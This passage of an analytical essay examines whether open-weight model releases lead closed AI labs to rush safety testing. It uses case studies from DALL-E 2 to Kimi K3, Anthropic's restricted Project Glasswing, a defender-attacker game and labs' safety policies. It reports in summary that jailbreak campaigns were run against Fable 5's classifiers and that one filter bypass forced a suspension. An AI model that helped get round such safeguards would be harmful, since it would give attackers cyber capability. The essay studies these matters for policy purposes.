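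### DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion

OpenAI's DALL-E 2 makes images from written descriptions. About 25 outside researchers began looking for its flaws in February 2022, the Washington Post reported in *AI-generated images, like DALL-E, spark rival brands and controversy*. OpenAI then gave access to 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users, and from April it added 1,000 people a week. On July 20, OpenAI said in *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) that it would invite a million people from its waiting list over the coming weeks, but it gave no date for ending the list.

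The startup Stability AI released an open rival, Stable Diffusion, on August 22 (Willison, *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, 2022). OpenAI ended DALL·E's waiting list 37 days later. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge attributed this partly to open source. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) instead credits stronger filters and new ways to detect misuse, and mentions no rival. Both explanations may be right. OpenAI published no figures on how much the filters had improved, so outsiders can't tell whether the safety work happened to be finished in September.

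The biggest acceleration in access to DALL-E came before Stable Diffusion's release. At 1,000 people a week, OpenAI would have needed about 19 years to admit a million users. In July it announced that it would admit them within weeks, and the announcement came within days of the public launch of Midjourney, a closed rival. VentureBeat mentions both Midjourney and Stable Diffusion as context for the end of the waiting list. By then DALL-E had 1.5 million users, so OpenAI had probably already carried out most of the July plan. Stable Diffusion may have brought the end of the waiting list forward by a few weeks, but it can explain the July acceleration only if OpenAI expected its release.

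OpenAI had a commercial reason to end its waitlist. Five weeks later, OpenAI's *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022) reported more than 3 million users, twice as many as in September. OpenAI also began letting companies build DALL-E into their own software. These companies had been able to use Stable Diffusion for free since August, so if OpenAI was hurrying because of the open model, it is odd that it made them wait until November.

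Some observers thought Stable Diffusion had made OpenAI more cautious. *OpenAI removes the waitlist for DALL-E 2, allowing anyone to sign up* suggests the company released DALL-E 2 slowly to avoid the growing controversy around the open model. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* describes a filter for unwanted images that users could adjust, and some users were soon making abusive pictures of real people.

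There is no sign that OpenAI cut its testing, since the outside researchers began their work before the first preview. But it did relax a safeguard in September, a week before ending the waiting list, when it allowed uploaded pictures with realistic faces, again citing better safety systems. In July it had still rejected them, as the outside testers had recommended. OpenAI had begun to loosen its rules on faces in June, two months before Stable Diffusion came out, so the open model is at most part of the explanation.

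OpenAI may also have helped to create its open rival. Casper, Christoffersen and Yew blame the company for publishing its work on DALL-E 2 in April, in *OpenAI developed DALLE-2. Then StabilityAI made an open source copycat*. If they are right, keeping customers on the waiting list for longer would not have delayed the copies, because the copiers needed OpenAI's ideas more than access to its product.

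Stability AI did not fully control the timing of its release. It first released a hosted version, and according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), someone leaked the weights 12 days later. A leak like this can also surprise a lab that has planned its release around an open developer's announced schedule.

### DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek published R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, on January 20, 2025. BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype* reported that about a week later, Altman praised what R1 could do for its price and promised that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". Silicon UK's *OpenAI’s Altman Promises ‘Much Better’ Models After DeepSeek Reveal* took this to mean that the company would fast-track them. Altman's remark links an open rival to earlier releases more directly than any other remark by the head of a frontier lab.

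Two launches soon followed R1. OpenAI released o3-mini, a small reasoning model, on January 31, about when it had planned to, and published the model's system card the same day. It had said in December that o3-mini would arrive around the end of January. Three days before R1 came out, Altman thanked outside safety testers, said the final version of o3-mini was ready and promised it in about two weeks.

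OpenAI released its deep research tool on February 2, less than a week after Altman's post. It had not announced a date for the tool, so this may have been one of the releases Altman meant. Less than a week is too short to build and test such a product, but long enough to rush out one that is nearly finished. OpenAI also had to catch up with a closed rival, Google, which had launched a tool with the same name in December.

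OpenAI published the system card for deep research on February 25, when it was extending the tool to more users, 23 days after the first subscribers got access. Those subscribers were using the product before outsiders could read how OpenAI had tested it, and OpenAI did some of that testing between the two launches. This does not prove that OpenAI cut any tests.

R1 had a clearer effect on OpenAI's prices and its attitude to open models. The company made o3-mini available to free users, who had not had a reasoning model before. Altman said that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history and needed a different open-source strategy (Fortune, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’*, 2025). In his full answer, which Willison reproduces, he added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that this was not its highest priority.

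OpenAI was investigating whether DeepSeek had distilled its models, but Altman seemed unworried. According to The Hill, he said "People will distill our models" and then "Whatever, that's fine." A lab that mainly feared copying would have had reason to release later, so Altman's promise to release sooner makes more sense if OpenAI saw DeepSeek as a competitor that could make progress on its own.

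### gpt-oss

OpenAI's new open-source strategy led to gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. The company planned to release it in June 2025 but postponed it because of a research result that Altman called "unexpected and quite amazing", according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’* (2025). In July, about a week before the new date, Altman postponed it again for more safety tests and could not say how long they would take.

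Altman explained that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back" (BGR, *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again*). Aidan Clark, who led the work, also wrote that OpenAI could not withdraw this model from use (The Decoder, *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns*, 2025). OpenAI released gpt-oss on August 5 (Goldman, *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, 2025), about three weeks later than it had planned in July.

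As part of the extra testing, OpenAI took the unusual step of training copies of gpt-oss to carry out malicious tasks, to find out how dangerous the model could become in the wrong hands. According to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. They object that this standard shifts whenever someone else releases a more dangerous model. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published similarly capable models without comparable evaluations.

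Open rivals may therefore have influenced gpt-oss in two opposite ways. They probably helped persuade OpenAI to publish weights, which made longer testing worthwhile. But their models also made it easier for gpt-oss to pass that testing, because OpenAI compared its danger with theirs.

OpenAI may have had other reasons for the delay. Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch* notes that Moonshot introduced Kimi K2, another open model, in the same week. OpenAI may have wanted to avoid an unflattering comparison. It may also have wanted to coordinate the release with GPT-5, which came out two days after gpt-oss. Still, OpenAI did carry out the malicious training, so safety was probably not just an excuse.

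### GPT-4o, a comparison with a closed rival

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, one day before Google's developer conference. In July the Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed the model's tests for catastrophic risks into one week to meet the launch date, and had invited staff to a launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its safety teams but denied cutting corners.

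The GPT-4o case is better evidence that a lab shortened its tests than anything in the four open cases, because it concerns the tests directly. It is weaker evidence about the release date, because OpenAI seems to have scheduled the launch first and fitted the testing in before it, and outsiders don't know whether it would have launched later without Google's conference. OpenAI published the model's system card in August, 87 days after the launch.

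A week may also have seemed enough because GPT-4o was faster and better with sound and images than GPT-4, but not much more capable at the tasks that worry safety teams most. OpenAI was also using a new testing procedure, and staff unfamiliar with it may have needed longer than their managers expected.

OpenAI faced open competition even in this case. In April Meta had announced that it was training a much larger open model, and 71 days after GPT-4o's launch it published Llama 3.1 405B, which was then close to the frontier. But Meta had given no release date for that model, so its plans do not easily explain why GPT-4o launched one day before Google's conference, whose date was already public.

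### How the cases compare with the predictions

| Release | Main rival | Release date | Testing | Closest prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Open | Kept to plan | Continued as planned | No prize, so no hurry |
| DALL-E 2 | Open and closed | Perhaps earlier | No known cut; one safeguard relaxed | Unclear |
| o3-mini | Open | Kept to plan | No known cut | Little or no effect |
| Deep research | Open and closed | Unknown | Partly after first access | Unclear |
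| gpt-oss | Open | About three weeks later | Extended | More harm at stake, so longer testing |
| GPT-4o | Closed | Just before a rival's event | Reportedly one week | Preemption |

GPT-4o fits the preemption game best, because OpenAI expected a rival to make announcements on a known date and moved just before it. In the game-theoretic models, a lab may also hurry to beat an open developer, but only before the open model comes out. In the cases of GPT-2, DALL-E 2 and R1, people look for the effect after the open release, when the first-mover prize is already gone. In the models, a lab in that position no longer risks losing the prize by finishing its tests.

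A lab might still hurry after an open release if customers are settling on the open model and becoming harder to win back. Each month of waiting then costs the lab more than that month's revenue. The single-lab calculation leaves this out because it assumes that, once an open equivalent exists, the lab earns the same amount each month however late it releases. DALL-E 2 is the most plausible example, because people still on its waiting list could download Stable Diffusion instead.

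The gpt-oss delay is in the direction the theory predicts, but the match isn't close enough to test the theory's numbers. An open developer can't fix its model after release, so it should expect more harm from any fault it misses. In the single-lab calculation, doubling the expected harm lengthens the test by 1.4 months. The extra three weeks for gpt-oss are shorter than that but not trivial. However, OpenAI chose this delay as an open developer, so it doesn't show how the company would treat a closed model under the same pressure.

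None of the four open cases contains good evidence that a lab cut its safety testing because of an open rival. At most, OpenAI may have released DALL-E 2 and deep research earlier than planned, and competition from closed labs could explain both.

### DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3

Two open releases in 2026 drew enough attention that closed labs might have responded to them. Liu (2026) reports in *China's DeepSeek Unveils New AI Model Just Hours After OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Release* that DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on April 24, hours after OpenAI released GPT-5.5. OpenAI was therefore not reacting to V4's launch, but it could have been trying to release its model before V4, which Gordon (2026) calls long-awaited in *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices*.

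But DeepSeek itself estimated that V4-Pro was three to six months behind the frontier, according to AI Central, so GPT-5.5 was unlikely to face an open equivalent that day. If DeepSeek had released V4 one day earlier, many people would probably have called GPT-5.5 a rushed response to it.

Kimi K3 was a more serious threat. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that K3, which Moonshot unveiled in mid-July, beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding (writing the visible part of websites and apps). Fortune (2026) quotes an analyst who thought the reaction was as exaggerated as the one to DeepSeek's release in 2025, but still expected K3 to threaten Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue.

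No closed lab is known to have moved a release because of K3. Several did release models that month, but the timing could be coincidence. Sankrityayan (2026), in *July 2026 AI Releases*, counted flagship or near-flagship models from four major labs in 31 days. If launches come at random at that rate, there is a 59% chance of at least one in any given week, so a major launch in the week after K3 was likely even if no lab was responding to it.

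Anthropic also could not freely choose its release dates. The US government had withdrawn Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models a month before K3 appeared, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026). A lab that has to wait for official permission may be unable to respond to an open rival even if it wants to.

It is also unclear how much K3 depended on Fable. The White House accused Moonshot of building K3 by distilling Fable, according to Build Fast with AI's *AI News Today July 23 2026* (2026). If K3 depended heavily on Fable, the models of copying apply, and under them Anthropic has a reason to hold back its next model. But Fable 5 came out only in June, so Moonshot had only weeks to use its answers and must have done most of the work on K3 without them.

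### Telling open rivals from closed ones

Moonshot and DeepSeek publish weights, but they also sell access to their models. For about ten days in July, K3 was available only through Moonshot's own service, so it competed with American labs as a cheap closed model would. Moonshot released the weights on July 27 (Ferreira, 2026, *Moonshot AI releases weights for Kimi-K3, firing a shot across the bow*). If a lab had rushed out a model on July 20, it might have been responding to K3's price and quality, to the coming weights, or to both.

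The two dates at least allow a rough comparison. Customers who only want a cheaper service can switch when the service opens, so a lab worried about them should respond then. Companies that need to run a model on their own machines, and criminals who want to remove its safeguards, have to wait for the weights. Moonshot paused new subscriptions only three days after the launch (Krywko, 2026, *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*), which may have made both groups want the weights more.

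Even this comparison isn't possible for DeepSeek R1, because DeepSeek offered a free app, a cheap service and the weights at about the same time. In the post, Altman praised R1 for its price and called DeepSeek "a new competitor" without mentioning open weights. OpenAI might have promised faster releases in the same words if a closed startup had offered R1 at that price.

Closed labs often launch within days or hours of each other. OpenAI and Anthropic released new models one after the other on September 23, 2026, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI、Anthropic同日模型大战，“是兄弟就砍一刀*, three weeks after Fable 5.1 and Astra came out two days apart. If two labs each released one model a month on a random day, their launches would fall within two days of each other about one time in six, and twice in a row about one time in 36. Such coincidences are more likely in practice, because labs avoid holidays and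 tend to prefer the same days of the week. Even so, the pattern suggests that these labs watch each other's release dates more closely than those of open developers. It doesn't show that they cut their tests, since a lab can also hold back a finished model until its rival releases one.

### The cases nobody remembers

People remember these cases because something visible happened, such as a public promise, a leak or two launches close together. Suppose open rivals speed up 10 of every 100 releases, and reporters write about 8 of those 10. Suppose reporters also write about 5 of the other 90 because an open model happened to come out at the same time. Open rivals then sped up 8 of the 13 reported releases. A reader who knew only those 13 would think open rivals usually speed up releases, when in this example they speed up only 10%.

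The selection of cases can also hide real effects. A lab that misses an announced date has to explain the delay, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, but outsiders will not notice when a lab brings forward a date it never announced. The clearest change among the four cases was a delay, which is therefore weaker evidence against the claim than it seems.

A lab may shorten testing without changing a release date. If it expects an open equivalent within months, it can plan three weeks of testing instead of six from the start, and then keep to that plan. Changed release dates can reveal changes of plan, but the claim about open replication is mostly about how labs make their initial plans.

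The focus on OpenAI adds another bias. Altman often announces plans on social media, and several of the company's current and former employees have talked to reporters about its testing. Anthropic, Google and xAI may have changed as many dates with less publicity. A fairer test would cover every model these labs finished over several years. It would compare the testing time planned when an open developer was close with the time planned when none was, and separate out the launches that coincided with a closed rival's. Labs could do this from their own records, but outsiders usually learn a planned date only if the lab announces it or someone leaks it.

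## Can a lab use the months before open copies arrive?

A lab that expects an open equivalent within months can use that time to help defenders. Anthropic tried this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model so good at hacking that the company gave it only to selected organisations. The aim was for them to repair their software before attackers had anything similar. They found thousands of serious flaws, but repairs were slow, and an open model with comparable skill at writing exploits came out in August.

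### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7 and said it did not plan to make it generally available. It set up Project Glasswing, which gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. According to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free usage and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

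In an earlier test, Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to turn flaws it had found in the Firefox browser into working exploits, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the test with Mythos Preview, the model succeeded 181 times. Willison (2026) quotes these figures in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers*. He remarks that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to create buzz, but still considers restricting Mythos to security researchers a reasonable trade-off. As evidence from outside Anthropic, he cites maintainers of the Linux kernel and of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, who had begun to receive many accurate bug reports written with AI.

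In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) denies that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models do, and objects that Anthropic withholds the details outsiders need to check this. Anthropic acknowledges that many public models can already find large numbers of flaws, but claims that Mythos Preview has a bigger advantage in finding the most sophisticated flaws and in exploiting them. AISI's tests support the claim about exploitation, because Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks.

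In April, Anthropic explained Project Glasswing by saying that such capabilities would soon spread. On June 2, it extended access to about 150 more organisations. In the announcement, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it said it expected that within 6 to 12 months many other AI companies would have models of this class and could release them without safeguards against misuse.

Others expected open developers to catch up at about the same time or sooner. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quotes Alex Stamos of the security company Corridor as saying that defenders had "something like six months" before open models caught up in finding bugs. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that Andrew Strait of AISI estimated open models were five to seven months behind the leading systems. Anthropic's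 range concerns many companies, open or closed, but a single open developer is enough to give attackers the capability.

### From restricted access to general release

On June 9, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released a successor, Claude Fable 5, the first Mythos-class model available to everyone. Anthropic gave Glasswing partners the same underlying model without the cybersecurity filters, under the name Claude Mythos 5.

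Anthropic said in April that it would first try new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model. Fable 5 then came with classifiers, separate AI systems that detect risky requests and pass them to the weaker Opus 4.8. The classifiers covered cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and attempts at distillation. When testers didn't try to evade them, the classifiers kept Fable from making progress on hacking tasks. When an outside partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, Fable complied with none of the harmful single requests.

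The US government, AISI, private companies and Anthropic's own staff attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours in the weeks before launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful help. But AISI had made progress towards one in what Anthropic called a brief initial testing window. A longer window might have shown whether AISI could find one.

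The only reason Anthropic gave for the release date was that its safeguards were now robust enough. It did not cite rivals' progress. It said it wanted to release Fable as soon as it safely could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards", and it had doubled the staff working on the problem in the month before launch. The main effect of the hurry was therefore that the safeguards blocked more requests than they needed to, which made Fable less useful to biologists and security researchers. Anthropic planned to narrow the filters later.

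The timing is still a reason for doubt. On June 2 Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built strong enough safeguards, but a week later it had them. Testing had been going on for weeks by then, so the earlier statement may have been cautious, but outsiders cannot tell what changed that week. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that Anthropic went from "no safeguards are sufficient" to a public version in less than three months.

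Fable 5 stayed public for three days. On June 12 the US government applied export controls after learning that Amazon researchers had got the model to identify software flaws despite its filters. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls 18 days later, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases.

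Anthropic argued that the bypass had exposed nothing special. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. This is the marginal-risk argument again, but applied to models people could already use. Anyone with those models could check the claim, unlike a lab's forecast about an open equivalent that does not exist yet.

### Finding flaws faster than fixing them

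The head start is useful only if defenders repair the flaws they find. By May 22, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 of high or critical severity. Anthropic's update from that day, *Project Glasswing* (2026), gives the most detail on open-source software, where Mythos Preview had scanned over 1,000 projects.

| Stage, for serious flaws in open-source software | Number by May 22 |
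|---|---|
| Mythos Preview rated the flaw high or critical | 6,202 |
| Security firms or Anthropic assessed it | 1,752 |
| They confirmed it as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Anthropic reported it to the maintainers | 530 |
| Maintainers patched it | 75 |

The last two rows include some flaws that Anthropic reported without a full assessment. Schneier's complaint that almost nobody had patched anything is fair, since maintainers had fixed only 14% of the flaws reported to them. Anthropic expected more patches soon, because maintainers usually have 90 days to fix a flaw before the finder makes it public. Some maintainers, many of them volunteers, had asked the company to report more slowly.

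Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks. If that average covers only finished patches, it is too low, because it leaves out the flaws that are taking longest to patch.

Companies repairing their own code moved much faster. In three weeks, users of Anthropic's Claude Security tool patched more than 2,100 flaws with Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could use. This result counts against a long period of exclusive access, because most defenders are not partners. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations will need the best security tools, but by June it had admitted about 200.

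The speed of repair can matter more than the length of the head start. Anthropic estimated that nearly 3,900 of the flaws its open-source scan had already found would prove genuine and serious. At a hypothetical rate of 50 fixes a week, maintainers would need a year and a half to repair them. At 200 a week, they would need about 20 weeks. Funding maintainers could therefore help more than any realistic delay of a release.

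### A game between defenders and attackers

Landolt and colleagues suggested that defenders have Mythos Preview to themselves for 24 weeks, the figure mentioned in the single-lab calculation. They got it from a game in which the lab moves first and chooses a window *W*, the number of weeks during which only the defender has the new AI model. The lab can instead release the model to everyone immediately or withhold it from everyone.

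A defender and an attacker then compete over a few software flaws for 48 weeks. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. The attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit. Each side takes one step a week on one flaw. Every step except shipping can fail, and a player can retry a failed step the next week. Users take nine weeks to install a patch everywhere, and the attacker does less damage each week as the patch spreads. The attacker can also study a published patch to work out the flaw it repairs.

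A step that succeeds with probability *κ* each week takes 1/*κ* weeks on average. With Mythos Preview, the attacker finds a flaw with probability 0.31 and writes an exploit with probability 0.26, which takes 3.2 + 3.8, or about 7.1 weeks. The same sum for each case, using Landolt and colleagues' rates for a single flaw, gives these averages:

| Who has Mythos Preview (others have Opus 4.6) | Patch ships after | Exploit is ready after | Who is ahead |
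|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 13.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks | Attacker, by 1.5 weeks |
| Defender only | 10.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks | Defender, by 1.5 weeks |
| Everyone | 10.2 weeks | 7.1 weeks | Attacker, by 3.1 weeks |

Giving everyone the better model helps the attacker more than the defender, because the new model improves most at writing exploits and the defender has more steps to complete. Landolt and colleagues also found that the attacker gained more, over a longer series of models. When both sides moved from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34, while the defender was hardly better off.

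With two flaws, the lab's best window was 24 weeks. Compared with immediate public release, it lowered the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27, the same level as when everyone had GPT-4o. The defender gained 3.48 units, where one unit is the damage an attacker does in a week with a fully exposed flaw. Subtracting 0.05 for each week of delay, 1.2 in all, leaves a net gain of 2.28. If the attacker stayed a generation behind throughout, the defender would gain about 3.75, so extending the window beyond 24 weeks could add very little.

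The conclusion that defenders should get early access is more robust than the estimated number of weeks. Landolt and colleagues repeated the calculation with 150 random variations of the capabilities for each step from one AI model to the next. Early access for defenders was best in 80% to 95% of these draws, depending on the step, and in 95% for the step to Mythos Preview. But these calculations covered a single flaw, for which the median window was only 12 weeks. Going from one flaw to two thus doubled the best window, and Glasswing's partners faced thousands of flaws, although they could work on many at once.

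The weekly probabilities are based on estimates, not direct measurements. Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 play five security experts, who read benchmark results and estimated how often each step would succeed. The five estimates differed somewhat, and the random variations reflect those differences. But five roles played by one AI model probably share some of its mistakes, so the true uncertainty is likely larger.

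The cost of delay is also an assumption. Landolt and colleagues chose 0.05 from the range of values for which the lab's best choice is to wait, but for less than the maximum time. They note that the window a lab chooses for itself may fall short of what is best for society.

In the game, attackers also get the model's full ability as soon as the lab releases it. That may be too pessimistic, because Fable 5's classifiers kept public users from freely using its hacking ability. The defenders' advantage could therefore last beyond June 9, for as long as the classifiers held.

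### When an open equivalent ends the window

Landolt and colleagues leave competition between labs to future work, but it mattered almost immediately, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 only 16 days after the Glasswing announcement. AISI had estimated in February that cyber capabilities were doubling every 4.7 months, and both new models substantially exceeded that trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. TechInformed reports that by July, four publicly available closed models had completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack.

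A closed rival can at least filter what its customers do. An open equivalent takes away that protection too, and the game has no place for one, because its attackers must wait for the lab. Let *s* be the week in which defenders get the model, *r* the week of general release, and *X* the week in which an equally capable open model appears. If attackers get the capability at *r* or *X*, whichever comes first, the defenders' head start is

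min(*r*, *X*) − *s*.

Suppose defenders get access in week 4, the lab plans a general release in week 24, and an open equivalent appears in week 20. Defenders then have a 16-week head start. Postponing the general release to week 28 wouldn't lengthen it, because attackers would already have the open model. Giving defenders access in week 0 would add four weeks. In Landolt and colleagues' game, a lab that held its model back from week 20 to week 24 would lose 0.2 from its payoff for no benefit.

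The expected open model therefore makes it more urgent to give defenders early access and less useful to delay wider release for long. The convention of giving maintainers 90 days to fix a flaw adds to the urgency. If attackers get a comparable open model after 150 days, maintainers will have the full 90 days before then only for flaws found in the first 60. If defenders get the model two months late, maintainers won't have the full 90 days for any flaw found with it. Users also need time to install the patches.

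The recommended 168 days is near the middle of AISI's estimate of about 120 to 210 days for the lag in cyber capabilities. AISI treats this lag as time for people with the best closed systems to act before others get similar abilities without the same safeguards.

In July, the open models were still far behind. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall on the exploit-writing test that AISI and CAISI used, while the leading American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). In August, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which nearly matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits. A 24-week window starting on April 7 would have run until September 22, so its last weeks would have protected defenders less than planned. Many partners had started several weeks before April 7, so their 24 weeks would have ended close to GLM-5.3's release.

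Stamos's guess of six months was therefore slightly too long for exploit writing, and a defender who relied on the 12-month end of Anthropic's 6 to 12 month range would have been very late. GLM-5.3 was probably further behind in cyber work as a whole than in exploit writing.

If filters keep attackers from using the released model for hacking, the head start no longer depends on *r* and equals *X* − *s*. The lab can then sell the model to the public after nine weeks, as Anthropic did, without shortening the defenders' advantage. If the filters fail, the lab's own release ends that advantage, so testing them before general release is especially valuable. The cap on holding back also disappears if the open developer can only copy the released model, because *X* then comes after *r*.

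A lab can plan for 24 weeks and release its model sooner if an open equivalent appears, so it doesn't have to guess *X* exactly. But an early release is responsible only if the tests and safeguards are ready, so the lab has to finish them well before the planned date.

Open developers can themselves lengthen the time before open copies arrive. When Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October with less hacking ability, it said it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). That aim would still allow Moonshot to release an open model that matched the best closed one, which would be enough to end defenders' head start.

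In October Anthropic made Glasswing permanent by moving its members into a programme with three levels of access, which will include each new model. If Anthropic keeps releasing stronger models every few months, its vetted defenders can stay a generation ahead of open models without another long delay to a public release. The flaws they found earlier still need patches, though, each time open developers catch up with an older model.

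### Testing before the first stage

Defender-first release divides testing into two periods. The lab must decide when the model is safe enough for a few vetted organisations, and later when it is safe enough for everyone. Anthropic began using Mythos internally on February 24, six weeks before the announcement, and partners had it for several of those weeks. Anthropic therefore had little time for testing before the first outsiders got access.

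A shorter test may be sensible before a restricted release, because fewer people can misuse the model and the lab can withdraw it from all of them. In the single-lab calculation, the lab tested for 3.2 months when it expected 100 units of harm from an untested release. If an untested restricted release would cause only 40 units, and each month of waiting still counts as a loss of 10 units, the lab stops testing after 1.4 months.

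Restricted access also has dangers. Platformer notes that Mythos Preview gave thieves more reason to steal Anthropic's weights. A stolen copy could end the head start before any open developer caught up. The model could also make damaging mistakes on the systems it was supposed to protect, and billions of people depend on systems that Glasswing's partners run.

A lab that expects an open equivalent will shorten this first test further, even if it cares nothing about sales or being first. Each month of testing before defenders get access shortens their head start by a month. If the lab values that month at 5 units, an invented figure, each month of waiting loses 15 units instead of 10, and the lab stops testing after about 0.6 months. A lab can hurry the first stage because it takes the danger from open copies seriously, then use the remaining months before they arrive to test for the general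 release.

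## What do labs say about competition, and how far does it count as evidence?

Labs say that competition limits how careful any one of them can be. They usually mean competition from other closed labs or China, and they rarely connect open-weight models with shorter testing. OpenAI and Anthropic have also written competition into their safety policies, and under both, an open-weight model can reduce what the lab has promised to do.

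### OpenAI's clause on less careful rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous capability, "High" and "Critical". A High model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, for example by helping a person with basic training make a known biological weapon. A Critical model creates a new kind of threat. Severe harm means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI promises not to release a High model until its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk.

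The framework makes an exception if another frontier developer develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" this. It may then adjust the safeguards it requires in that capability area if it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announces the change publicly, and keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

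This clause does not distinguish between open and closed developers, so an open-weight release could trigger it. GLM-5.3 may already qualify. It can build complete exploits, which fits part of OpenAI's definition of High cyber capability, and simple techniques got past most of its safeguards. OpenAI could also easily meet the condition about staying more protective, because users of an open model can remove its refusals altogether. The main remaining restraint is OpenAI's own judgement of the overall risk.

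OpenAI has to confirm that the event has occurred, so expecting an open model would not be enough. The clause therefore allows a version of the discounted-harm argument once a dangerous rival model exists, but it does not let OpenAI do less now on the grounds that an equivalent is months away.

The clause is about safeguards and leaves the tests for dangerous capabilities in place. But a lower standard is quicker to test. If every attempted attack on a filter failed, OpenAI would need about 300 independent attempts to be 95% confident that the filter stops at least 99% of such attacks, but only about 30 to be equally confident that it stops at least 90%.

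Open models can also influence OpenAI's decisions less visibly. When its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk" from dangerous models that others have already deployed. The framework's three conditions apply only to a formal adjustment, so this judgement could change without an announcement.

Critics objected to the clause when it appeared, according to Fortune (2025). They objected to the sentence in OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that says the company "may adjust" its requirements. The next sentence gives the conditions for an adjustment, so the criticism describes the clause's purpose more fairly than its details. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August it was preparing a new version and tightening its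 internal controls, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

### Anthropic's conditional promises to wait

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, included a commitment to pause that did not depend on what other companies did. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the requirement to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures could not keep up. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the commitment as covering both development and deployment.

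Anthropic dropped that commitment on February 24, 2026. The reason, according to the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is that if one careful developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen", so the change is better evidence that it expects pressure from rivals than that rivals had already forced it to do less. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic executive as telling TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

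Anthropic has replaced the old commitment with two promises to delay, both of which depend on its competitors. The promises apply only to "highly capable" models. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research has dramatically accelerated AI progress.

The first promise applies when Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second promise applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make the same argument about its own. Anthropic will then delay until its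 protections are at least as good as theirs.

A single open developer close behind Anthropic could release it from both promises, even if every closed lab were careful. If that developer will soon have a highly capable model, Anthropic no longer has the lead that the first promise requires. The second promise also lapses unless the developer can argue convincingly that it has contained the risk, which is hard when users can remove the safeguards.

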